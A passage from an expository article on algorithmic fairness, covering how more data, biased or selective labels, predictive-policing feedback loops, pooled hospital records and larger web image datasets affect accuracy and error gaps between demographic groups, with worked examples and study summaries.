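Seedat and colleagues repeated the sorting on increasingly large portions of their data. In the two datasets they show, the share of ambiguous records rose as they added patients, probably because small samples contain few patients who resemble each other. If one patient in 1,000 has a given combination of values, that patient will have an average of 0.1 matches among 100 other patients and 100 matches among 100,000. The model can fit the outcome of a patient who resembles nobody else in the sample, but not once the sample includes similar patients with different outcomes.

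They conclude that blindly adding data can sometimes do harm. Their experiment supports a narrower reading, because the larger sample revealed uncertainty that was not visible in the small one, and did not make the patients less predictable. A developer who saw only the small sample might have expected too much of the model.

Seedat and colleagues hid the variables in four medical datasets and restored them one at a time, starting with those least correlated with the outcome. The share of ambiguous records fell as they restored variables, with large drops when they restored the most informative ones. The researchers did not compare demographic groups, so the results do not show whether the added variables narrowed any gap between groups.

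### Thin credit files

Consumer credit offers better evidence about groups, because a credit file grows only when somebody borrows. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied American mortgage applicants using credit reports on 50 million people, linked to data on addresses, property and lenders. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and classed the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

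A rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on, which makes it hard to know whether the rejection was a mistake. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years. They compared these outcomes with VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

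The score's design might have caused this, since US law forbids using race in it. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 variables from the credit reports. They tried separate models for each group, and then gave the smaller group more weight in training. Neither changed the gap much. The same variables predicted default in much the same way in every group, so separate models added little.

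The contents of the credit files mattered more. VantageScore had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Its AUC was 0.72 for people with a serious past default and 0.82 for people with none. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default. Blattner and Nelson sorted the files into nine types by length, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Differences in the groups' mixes of file types accounted for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gaps.

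Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson tested whether this was because disadvantaged borrowers more often use payday lenders, which do not report to the main credit bureaus. Adding payday-loan records to their models did not narrow the gap. They cite earlier research in which payday applicants were already behind on more than half of the debts in their ordinary credit files, so the payday records may have repeated information the models already had. First defaults may also be harder to predict in groups with less stable incomes.

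### How much of the approval gap comes from noise

A less accurate score can keep good borrowers from getting loans. Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender that combines the score, other information such as the size of the deposit, and the average risk in the applicant's group:

estimate = (h₁ × score + h₂ × other information + h₀ × group average) / (h₁ + h₂ + h₀)

Each h is a precision, the inverse of a variance. The weights h₁ and h₂ are larger when the score and the other information are less noisy, and h₀ is larger when group members differ less in risk.

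Suppose a lender knows only an applicant's score and the group average, and the noise in the score has the same standard deviation as the true differences between applicants. The lender's estimate for the applicant then lies halfway between the group average and the score. If the noise has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as that of the true differences, the estimate moves only 1/(1 + 2.2²), or 17%, of the way from the average to the score. If the group average is below the approval threshold, the estimates for many good applicants will then be below it too.

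Blattner and Nelson estimated the noise using the fact that banks approve more borderline applicants shortly before regulators examine their lending in poorer areas. If lenders could not tell risky applicants from safe ones at all, these extra borrowers would default as often as the average borrower. The further their default rate is above that average, the better the lenders' information must be.

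The standard deviation of the noise in applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. If the scores were equally precise, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from fewer rejections of good risks. For low-income applicants, however, the approval gap would narrow by only 0.8 percentage points. More accurate scores would also show that some of the loans lenders now approve are risky.

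These figures depend on a simplified market in which lenders compete perfectly and do not vary their interest rates. The model also leaves the groups' actual default risks unchanged, so it cannot show what would happen if incomes became more equal. The variables lenders already use besides the credit score do seem to help, since the gaps in mistaken rejections grew when Blattner and Nelson removed them.

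### Later evidence on credit records

A better model may provide some of the accuracy that seemed to require new data. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) combined a neural network with gradient boosting and trained the model on 79 variables of the kind that conventional scores use. The model's average AUC was about 91%, compared with 85% for a conventional score, and accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. They attribute this to better predictions for people with thin files or past defaults.

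Albanesi and Vamossy asked a different question from Blattner and Nelson, although they present the two results as conflicting. Blattner and Nelson's own models only matched the commercial score, so their study could not rule out that a much better model was possible. Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit report, not just mortgage applicants, and their data recorded zip codes but not race. Their improvement still shows that an existing model's error can be well above the irreducible error, even in a mature industry.

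Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) had better information on race in *Credit Access in the United States*, which linked census records to the credit files of more than 25 million people. They found that Black Americans were about as likely as others to have a credit file, and that at age 30 they had an average of 10 accounts, compared with 11 for white Americans. A shortage of accounts therefore cannot be the main reason for the difference in average credit scores, which in 2020 were 621 for Black Americans and 719 for white Americans.

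Missed payments explained much more. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had fallen at least 90 days behind on a bill or debt in the previous four years, most commonly on household bills such as phone and electricity. Adding rent or utility payments to credit files could help people who pay on time but have never borrowed, but it could also lower the scores of others in the same group whose missed payments do not yet appear.

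### When better prediction widens a gap

A more informative variable does not necessarily bring the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together. Suppose the employer in the job example gives applicants with a low qualification a short work trial, and 20% of them pass. Of those who pass, 80% would do well in the job, compared with 5% of those who fail. The table shows the most accurate rule at each level of information.

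| What the employer knows | Positive predictions, A | Positive predictions, B | Gap in positive predictions | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Qualification | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 24 points |
| Qualification and work trial | 68% | 44% | 24 points | 4.8 points |
| Who would do well | 50% | 35% | 15 points | 0 points |

Adding the first variable creates gaps between the groups in both true positive rate (TPR) and the rate of positive predictions, and adding the second narrows them. With perfect information, the TPR gap disappears, but the gap in positive predictions equals the 15-point difference in base rates. Whether a new variable helps on a given measure depends on which variables the model already had.

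Better prediction could widen the racial gap in credit scores. Bakker and colleagues found that among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people became seriously late on a payment in the next four years. They calculate that if scores also used the predictive information in race, the Black-white gap would grow from 100 points to about 130. They also cite a 2022 study of mortgage applications by Fuster and colleagues, in which more account information would have widened the gap.

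### Proxies, privacy and missing entries

Some new variables may be proxies for group membership. Blattner and Nelson's machine learning models predicted minority and low-income status from credit variables better than a simple logistic regression did. Adding a proxy can still narrow the gaps between groups, as neighbourhood variables did in the Wisconsin court records, though adding race itself widened them.

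A variable can also predict well but be a poor basis for a decision. Bakker and colleagues found that parents' credit scores accounted for roughly a third of the differences in repayment by race, parental income and home town. A lender that used these scores would charge people more because their parents had financial difficulties, and the disadvantage would pass to their own children.

People with the shortest credit histories would have to give up the most privacy to supply the extra data. A bank statement can reveal someone's illnesses, religion and friends as well as their rent payments, while an applicant with a long credit history may never have to show one. Many of the new variables would also be missing for the people they are meant to help. Someone who pays rent in cash or lives with relatives has no rent record, just as someone lenders have always refused has no loan record.

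Blattner and Nelson warn that this can perpetuate itself, because people who cannot borrow do not build the records that would let them borrow later. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that banks could lend to some people with low scores "and see who pays", as some financial technology companies already do. The lender would lose money on loans that fail, and borrowers who default would end up with worse credit files.

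## When the recorded outcome is itself biased

A bank that lends to people with low scores records correctly who repays. But in many datasets, the label is a stand-in for the outcome that matters, as when arrests are used to measure crime or supervisors' ratings to measure good work. If the difference between the label and the outcome depends on a person's group, the label is biased, and adding more people with labels from the same source preserves the bias.

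### An example with missing records

Suppose the employer in the job example hires 1,000 people from each group regardless of qualification. In group B, 350 people (35%) do well, but supervisors record only 70% of these successes. They record everyone else's results correctly. The recorded success rate in group B is 0.35 × 0.70, or 24.5%, and a model trained on more and more of these records converges on that figure. The test set has the same faulty labels, so its success rate for group B is also 24.5%, and the model appears accurate.

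The measured gap depends on whom the supervisors overlook. The table shows two possible cases for the rule that predicts success for everyone with a high qualification. Its TPR in group A is 84%, as before.

| Group B | True outcomes | Overlooked at random | Overlooked only if qualification is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, high qualification | 210 | 147 | 210 |
| Successes, low qualification | 140 | 98 | 35 |
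| Base rate | 35% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| TPR | 60% | 60% | 86% |
| TPR gap (A minus B) | 24 points | 24 points | −2 points |

In the last column, a benchmark would show almost no disparity, although the rule still misses 140 of the 350 people who do well.

When supervisors overlook people at random, the measured gap is correct, but a worse rule scores higher on the recorded outcomes. Only 49% of highly qualified people in group B have a recorded success, so a model that can use group membership would predict failure for everyone in group B. In that group, this rule is 75.5% accurate on the recorded outcomes, compared with 74.9% for the original rule, but only 65% accurate on the true outcomes, compared with 77%. With unlimited data, the model would certainly choose the worse rule, whereas in a small sample the recorded success rate might be above half by chance, and the model would keep the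 original rule.

### Medical costs as a measure of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a biased label in a commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care. Patients who scored in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

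The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had average costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had more severe diabetes, for example, and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher.

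The reason was that spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, childcare and distrust of the health system. They also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

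Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on selection by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same patients and variables, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model. Black patients made up 11.9% of the whole sample.

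| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The share remained well below the simulated 46.5%, probably because the simulation compared patients by their actual illnesses, which a model can only predict.

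Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, close to the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. If the same number of patients had been chosen by predicted illness, 29.2% would have been Black.

The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on a larger set of 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the patients, variables and training process the same. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

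A count of chronic conditions can also be biased if doctors diagnose a smaller share of Black patients' illnesses. The blood pressure and blood sugar readings depend less on doctors' judgment, and they support the finding.

Adding variables can make a biased label more harmful. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) cites research in which removing some variables improved predictions of the true, unrecorded outcome. In the health example, adding a patient's distance from the nearest clinic might improve predictions of cost, but it would lower the scores of sick people who struggle to reach a doctor.

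### Biased labels compared with missing people

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased labels do more harm than a shortage of people from a group. They used seven datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and two collections of medical images. In the training data, they removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group, or changed some or all of that group's positive outcomes to negative. They did not alter the test sets, so the false labels could not distort the evaluation.

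Under-representation harmed fairness less than earlier research had suggested. Label bias did more harm, especially when the data also included variables that revealed people's group. This may be because, as in the job example, the model can reject everyone in group B only if it can tell who belongs to that group.

The comparison depends on how much of each bias the researchers add, and changing every positive outcome in a group is extreme. Some of the original labels may already be biased. COMPAS, for instance, can record only the reoffending that authorities detect.

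### Outcomes that exist only for some people

In the selective labels problem, every recorded outcome may be correct, but an earlier decision determined whose outcomes anyone could observe. A court can observe reoffending only among defendants it releases, and a lender can observe repayment only among applicants it approves. Kuhlman and colleagues point out that doctors' biases can affect which patients they test.

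Suppose the employer now hires only people with a high qualification, and supervisors record everyone's performance correctly. Of the 600 people hired from group A, 420 did well, as did 210 of the 300 hired from group B. The rule predicted success for everyone hired, so the measured TPR is 100% in both groups and the gap is zero. The true gap is still 24 points, because the employer turned away 80 people in group A and 140 in group B who would have done well. Hiring more people in this way would not reveal the gap, because the employer would still have no performance records for those it turned away.

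*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers filling in the missing outcomes with predictions from a second model. The estimated gap is only as accurate as those predictions. In the job example, the second model would have no records of people with a low qualification. If it predicted that 5% of them would do well, instead of the true 20%, the estimated TPRs would be 95% and 86%, a gap of about 10 points.

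The employer could instead hire 100 randomly chosen applicants with a low qualification. About 20% would do well, with a 95% margin of error of 8 percentage points, which would be enough to show that 5% was too low.

### Feedback loops in police records

A feedback loop arises when a system's decisions shape the records it later learns from. Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and these crimes enter the records used for the next prediction.

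Lum and Isaac (2016) studied drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?*. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

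They then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a vendor of policing software, to the city's police records for 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black people for extra policing at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

In this first simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would not find extra crimes. In a second, they increased the recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and added these crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted places rose further and further above those for other places.

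Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained this effect with a simple mathematical model. An urn contains red balls for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day works as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random. Red sends the only police officer to A, and black sends the officer to B.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

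Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, but old records supply 600 red balls and 300 black ones. The share of red balls will almost certainly stay close to two thirds however long the process runs, so the records added each day never correct the original imbalance. An officer who chose an area at random each day would eventually learn that the crime rates were equal.

Ensign and colleagues proved that if the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer ends up going only to B. If A and B start with equal numbers of balls, B receives 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%, of the new ones. Once B has 52.4% of all the balls, it receives 54.8% of the new ones, and so on.

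With rates this close, the shift is extremely slow. A rough calculation suggests that the number of black balls would have to grow about 30-billion-fold to make up 90% of the urn. In practice, the old records would matter much more than such a small difference in crime. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the system discards old records.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with Oakland data, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The two areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved towards 100%. Giving equal weight to crimes that residents report reduced the error but did not remove it.

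To correct this, Ensign and colleagues discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the system keeps 10% of the crimes found in A and 90% of those found in B. If crime rates are equal, records from both areas then accumulate at the same pace, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues caution that the method might fail if the rates at which police discover crimes and residents report them do not match the true crime rates.

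### Whether the loops occur in practice

These loops depend on three assumptions: patrols follow past records, patrols affect how many crimes are recorded, and nobody corrects for that effect. The simulations also leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent crimes, recorded crime in the targeted places may fall instead of rising.

Critics of the Oakland study objected that people do not always use drugs at home, so estimates based on where users live may be wrong. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, not dealing. The simulated loop also doesn't depend on the estimates, because it starts from police records and adds the assumption about extra discoveries.

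Another objection is that real systems mostly use crimes that the public reports. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied such a system in three Los Angeles police divisions. Every day, an algorithm and a human analyst each mapped 20 small areas to patrol, and officers received one of the two maps at random. Both maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the marked areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but more crime also occurred in those areas, so the increase should be read with caution. Arrests per crime were similar on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third.

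The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have been biased themselves, so it does not show that either was fair. Algorithm days and analyst days also fed the same crime records, so a slow feedback loop would have affected both equally. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol. Lum adds in the HRDAG article that crime reports can be biased too, because some communities report a larger share of the crimes they experience than others do.

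*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems in Baltimore. Bias grew over time in most scenarios unless the pattern of crime shifted and drew police to other neighbourhoods. Racial bias grew in fewer scenarios than bias between neighbourhoods, and feedback affected the three systems differently. The feedback loop is therefore a risk, but its strength depends on the system and the city.

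### Recovering the true pattern from biased labels

Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain assumptions, requiring equal true positive rates across groups on data with biased labels can be enough to find the best rule.

In a variation on the job example, group A has 750 people and group B has 250. Half of each group is highly qualified, and 70% of those people do well, compared with 30% of the rest. Supervisors overlook a random 30% of the successes in group B. Of the 125 highly qualified people in B, about 61 have a recorded success and 64 do not. Without a constraint, the model rejects all 125, which leads to about three fewer recorded errors than accepting them all would.

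If the TPRs must be equal, a model that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A. It would turn away 375 highly qualified people in A, about 262 of whom do well, and make 150 more errors. The most accurate model that meets the constraint therefore accepts the highly qualified people in both groups. This is also the best rule for the true outcomes.

The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that base rates are equal, that the best rule has the same error rate in both groups, and that successes are mislabelled at random. Group A must also be large enough, and the outcomes predictable enough, for the constraint to work. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) showed that Blum and Stangl's conditions on these quantities are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting, and extended the result to other kinds of error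 and data.

The choice of constraint matters because equalized odds fails under this kind of label bias, as Blum and Stangl showed. When a model correctly predicts a success that supervisors overlooked, the prediction is counted as a false positive, so even a perfect model seems to have a higher false positive rate in group B.

The assumption of equal base rates is plausible for some offences, where groups offend at similar rates but police arrest them at different rates. It does not hold in the original job example, where the best rule has unequal TPRs. The assumption that mislabelling is random matters just as much. If supervisors overlook only people with a low qualification, the measured TPRs in that example are 84% and 86%, and the constraint has almost nothing to correct.

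### Checking the labels

Some methods are designed to detect biased labels without access to the true ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) presents one for images in which people have outlined an object, such as a skin lesion. The method trains a model on some of the images and applies it to the others. It then counts the pixels where the model's high-confidence predictions differ from the human outline, and compares the groups. It can also estimate whether the outlines for one group tend to be too large or too small.

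Parikh and colleagues caution that these are indirect estimates, which may reflect the model's own errors. If a model has learned a mistake in the labels, its predictions will match the labels.

A small sample with carefully checked outcomes avoids this problem. Suppose the employer picks 400 people from group B at random and has independent assessors review their work. They would find that about 140 did well, or 35%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. That is clearly above the recorded 24.5%, and a million ordinary records would only estimate that wrong rate more precisely, to within 0.1 points. About 84 of the 140 would have a high qualification, which gives a TPR of 60%, with a margin of about 8 points. This would show that the 86% figure is wrong in the case where supervisors overlook only people with a low qualification.

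## Combining data from different sources

Even correctly labelled records can make a model less accurate if they describe people unlike those it will be used on. This risk is common because large datasets usually grow by adding records from another hospital, region or website, which also changes their mix of people. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) explain that records from a new source reduce the effect of chance but can also introduce this mismatch, known as distribution shift.

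### How extra records can increase error

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the risk of death for patients with certain symptoms. The true risk is 10% in both group A and group B, but the hospital has 10,000 records from A and only 100 from B. A neighbouring hospital, where the risk in group A is 8%, offers three times as many records from each group. The table shows the typical error of the estimate, in percentage points, for two possible risks in the neighbour's group B. All the numbers are invented.

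| | Group A | Group B, if the neighbour's risk is 8% | Group B, if the neighbour's risk is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own records only | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Own and neighbour's records | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

The extra records make the estimate for group A worse, because the hospital already had enough patients to estimate that risk well. If the neighbour's patients are similar enough, the records improve the estimate for group B, and the difference in error between the groups shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.5. Otherwise, they make the estimate for group B worse too, and the difference grows to 3.1 points.

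Shen and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of a distance δ between the training data and the target population. Suppose the first n₁ records come from a source at distance δ₁, and all later ones from a source at distance δ₂. If distances simply average, the distance for a training set of n records is

δ(n) = (n₁/n) × δ₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × δ₂

If 1,500 records come from the target hospital (δ₁ = 0) and the rest from a source at distance 0.2, the training set is at distance 0.1 when it has 3,000 records and 0.18 when it has 15,000, because the second source makes up a larger share of the data.

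Real distances rarely average so neatly. For a family of measures called f-divergences, a mixture is never farther from the target than the weighted average of its sources, but it can be closer. For example, a hospital with mostly male patients and one with mostly female patients may together resemble a population with equal numbers of each. Let c be the amount by which the mixture's distance falls below the weighted average. Shen and colleagues proved that adding n_k records from source k, for a new total of n, leaves the training set at least as far from the target as before if

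δ_k − c × n/n_k ≥ δ(n)

The new source must therefore be farther away than the enlarged training set, by enough to allow for sources offsetting each other. In earlier theorems, a greater distance goes with a higher upper bound on a model's error. The error itself may not rise, so experiments are needed to show whether adding a source does harm.

### Adding one hospital's patients to another's

Shen and colleagues used the eICU Collaborative Research Database, which covers 200,859 intensive care stays in 208 American hospitals. They selected the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 suitable stays each and predicted which patients would die using logistic regression, gradient boosting and an LSTM (a neural network for data recorded over time). They usually trained the models on 1,500 stays from each training hospital and tested them on 400 from the hospital of interest.

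Adding the same records could improve a model's performance at one hospital and slightly reduce it at another. With logistic regression, adding patients from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, hoping to predict which hospitals would be useful. A model trained at one hospital tended to perform worse at the other when the classifier could separate their records more easily, although the correlation was modest (−0.30). Differences in the hospitals' mix of ages, sexes and races did not significantly predict performance, even though the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53%.

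At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture of patients from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. More flexible models may tolerate data from dissimilar hospitals better. At hospital 443, the LSTM improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

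The effects on the worst-served group were less consistent. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised that group's accuracy from 58% to 83% and cut the gap between the best and worst groups from 33 points to 5. Adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals widened the gap to 41 points. At hospital 199, however, adding data from the three most similar hospitals lowered the worst group's accuracy from 75% to 50% and widened the gap from 20 points to 45, even though overall AUC improved.

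Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the result at hospital 199. Only 42 of its 2,529 patients were Black and 3 were Asian, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven Black patients and often no Asian patients. In a group of four, one changed prediction can move accuracy from 75% to 50%. The hospital's result is therefore weak evidence about how the added records affected small groups.

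### The 2026 follow-up on ethnic groups

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) examined ethnic groups in the same 12 hospitals more systematically. They trained each model on 1,000 records from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another and measured the change in accuracy on 400 patients from the first. As a control, they trained on 2,000 records from the first hospital alone. In a separate experiment, they added only the second hospital's patients from one ethnic group. They used the same three types of model.

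Adding data from another hospital could improve accuracy overall but lower it for a smaller group. At hospital 458, adding any other hospital's data made the logistic regression more accurate overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly every addition made it less accurate for patients recorded as "other". At hospital 420, accuracy usually rose overall and for white patients but sometimes fell considerably for Black patients and those recorded as "other".

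Some of these losses also occurred when the extra records came from hospital 420 itself. Distribution shift between hospitals cannot explain those cases, so chance probably contributed. About 5% of the hospital's patients were Black, or roughly 18 in a test set of 400. With so few patients, one changed prediction changes the group's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Tan and colleagues averaged over five rounds of training and testing, which reduces this noise but does not remove it.

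They then tested three simple rules for choosing a hospital to add: pick the one with the highest share of patients from the group that needed help, the one with the most such patients, or the one whose patients from that group were most similar. With logistic regression and gradient boosting, none of these properties predicted how much the group's accuracy would change. With the LSTM, all three predicted the change for Black patients, but not consistently for other groups.

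This seems to conflict with the allocation model of Rolf and colleagues, in which a group's error falls as its numbers grow, but that model assumes that the new people resemble the group's existing members. Black patients at another hospital may have different illnesses, receive different treatment or have their measurements recorded differently, so adding their data does not necessarily reduce a model's error for Black patients at the first hospital.

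The additions were also often too small for the number of patients to matter much. Hospital 199 had only 42 Black patients, and no hospital had more than 61 Asian patients. Finding no relationship in such small groups is weak evidence that none exists. The experiment does show that patient counts were an unreliable guide for hospitals working with the kind of data they could obtain.

Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis on MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, treating elective, urgent and emergency admissions as separate sources. Adding elective patients to the urgent ones raised overall accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered it by 1.1 points for Hispanic patients. The results for individual ethnic groups are uncertain because the paper's appendix assigns the same accuracy changes to different groups in different tables. The paper's finding that the number of patients in a group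 did not predict its change in accuracy on this database is therefore weak evidence.

### Predicting the right number of deaths

Tan and colleagues found a better predictor in what they call mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that does die. It limits how accurate the model can be. If a group has N members, with FP false positives and FN false negatives, then

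mean discrepancy = |FP − FN| / N ≤ (FP + FN) / N = 1 − accuracy

If 5% of a group die and the model predicts death for 15%, at least 10% of its predictions must be wrong. Adding data from another hospital can cause this kind of error because death rates vary between hospitals. At hospital 73, only 1.9% of patients died, compared with 5% to 10% at the others, so training on records from elsewhere could lead a model to predict too many deaths there. In every minority group, accuracy tended to rise when adding a hospital reduced the gap between predicted and actual death rates (the mean discrepancy), and to fall when the gap grew.

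Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the mean discrepancy nearly equals the error rate when almost all of a model's errors are false positives. A low discrepancy also does not guarantee good predictions, since a model that wrongly predicts ten deaths and misses ten others has a discrepancy of zero. To choose hospitals by discrepancy, a developer must train a model with each candidate's data and know what happened to the group's patients, and could use the same information to measure accuracy directly.

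Recalibration is meant to correct a model's average predictions after training. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed outcomes without reversing the order of any two patients. They fitted it to 200 further records with the same mix of hospitals as the training data. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median or worst hospital for each group, averaged over the target hospitals.

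| Patients | Added hospital | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Best | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| Black | Median | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Black | Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | Best | +6.1 | +8.7 |
| Other | Median | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Other | Worst | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | Best | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| White | Median | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| White | Worst | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing a good hospital and recalibrating generally works best and also improves the worst cases. Their averages support both claims only for white patients. For Black patients, recalibration made both the best and the worst cases worse, though the differences are within the margins of error. For other patients, it improved the best case but made the worst case much worse. A likely reason is that most of the 200 records came from white patients and only about 10 to 20 of the records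 involved a death, so recalibration mainly fitted the model to white patients.

The gains in the "best" rows are also biased upward, because each is the highest of about a dozen noisy results and would probably be above zero even if no addition had any real effect. A hospital that had to choose before seeing the test results should expect a smaller improvement.

### Image collections from the web

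Web datasets grow similarly, by adding more pages and sometimes by loosening the rules for which pages to keep. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are public collections of about 400 million and 2 billion images, each paired with text from the page where it appeared. Developers use them to train CLIP models, which learn to match images with text.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared CLIP models trained on the two collections. They showed the models standardized portraits of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender. For each portrait, the model chose among eight captions, such as "a photo of a human being" and "a photo of a criminal". No portrait gives evidence of a crime, so every choice of "criminal" is an error. The table shows how often the models chose "criminal" for men, first when trained on the smaller dataset and then when trained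 on the larger one. The two smaller models have about 150 million parameters each (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and differ in how finely they divide an image. The large model has 428 million.

| | Small model, finer division | Small model, coarser division | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
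| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black-white gap | 26 → 23 points | 10 → 46 points | 4 → 16 points |

With the larger dataset, the small models chose "criminal" less often and the large model chose it much more often. The gap between Black and white men still widened in the coarser small model, because its error rate fell much further for white men than for Black men. With the smaller dataset, the gap had been small only because that model labeled nearly every man a criminal.

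Birhane and colleagues kept the model design, portraits and captions the same, but their comparison cannot isolate the effect of dataset size because they used models trained by other people, which differed in other ways. LAION-2B's creators had loosened the filter that checks whether an image matches its text, lowering the required similarity score from 0.30 to 0.28. The models also differed in batch size (the number of examples processed at a time) and length of training. Judging by their file names, those trained on the larger collection processed 32 to 34 billion examples, compared with about 13 billion for the others.

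Many of the 14 models that Birhane and colleagues tested were snapshots from consecutive stages of the same training run, so the reversal in the large model may depend on a single run with each dataset. They acknowledge that different captions or model designs could easily reverse the results. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier audit, reported that the average score for "criminal" on Black women's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.45 with the larger dataset. That audit used the same two datasets and portraits, so it is not independent confirmation.

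The contents of the datasets help explain why such associations persist. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used image models to label the perceived gender and race of people in almost 200 million image regions. Men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related text more often than expected. A linear formula based on how often each gender appeared with particular words predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in models trained on the dataset. This is a correlation, but it suggests that adding more data with the same associations would leave much of the bias in place.

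### Varying only the number of web images

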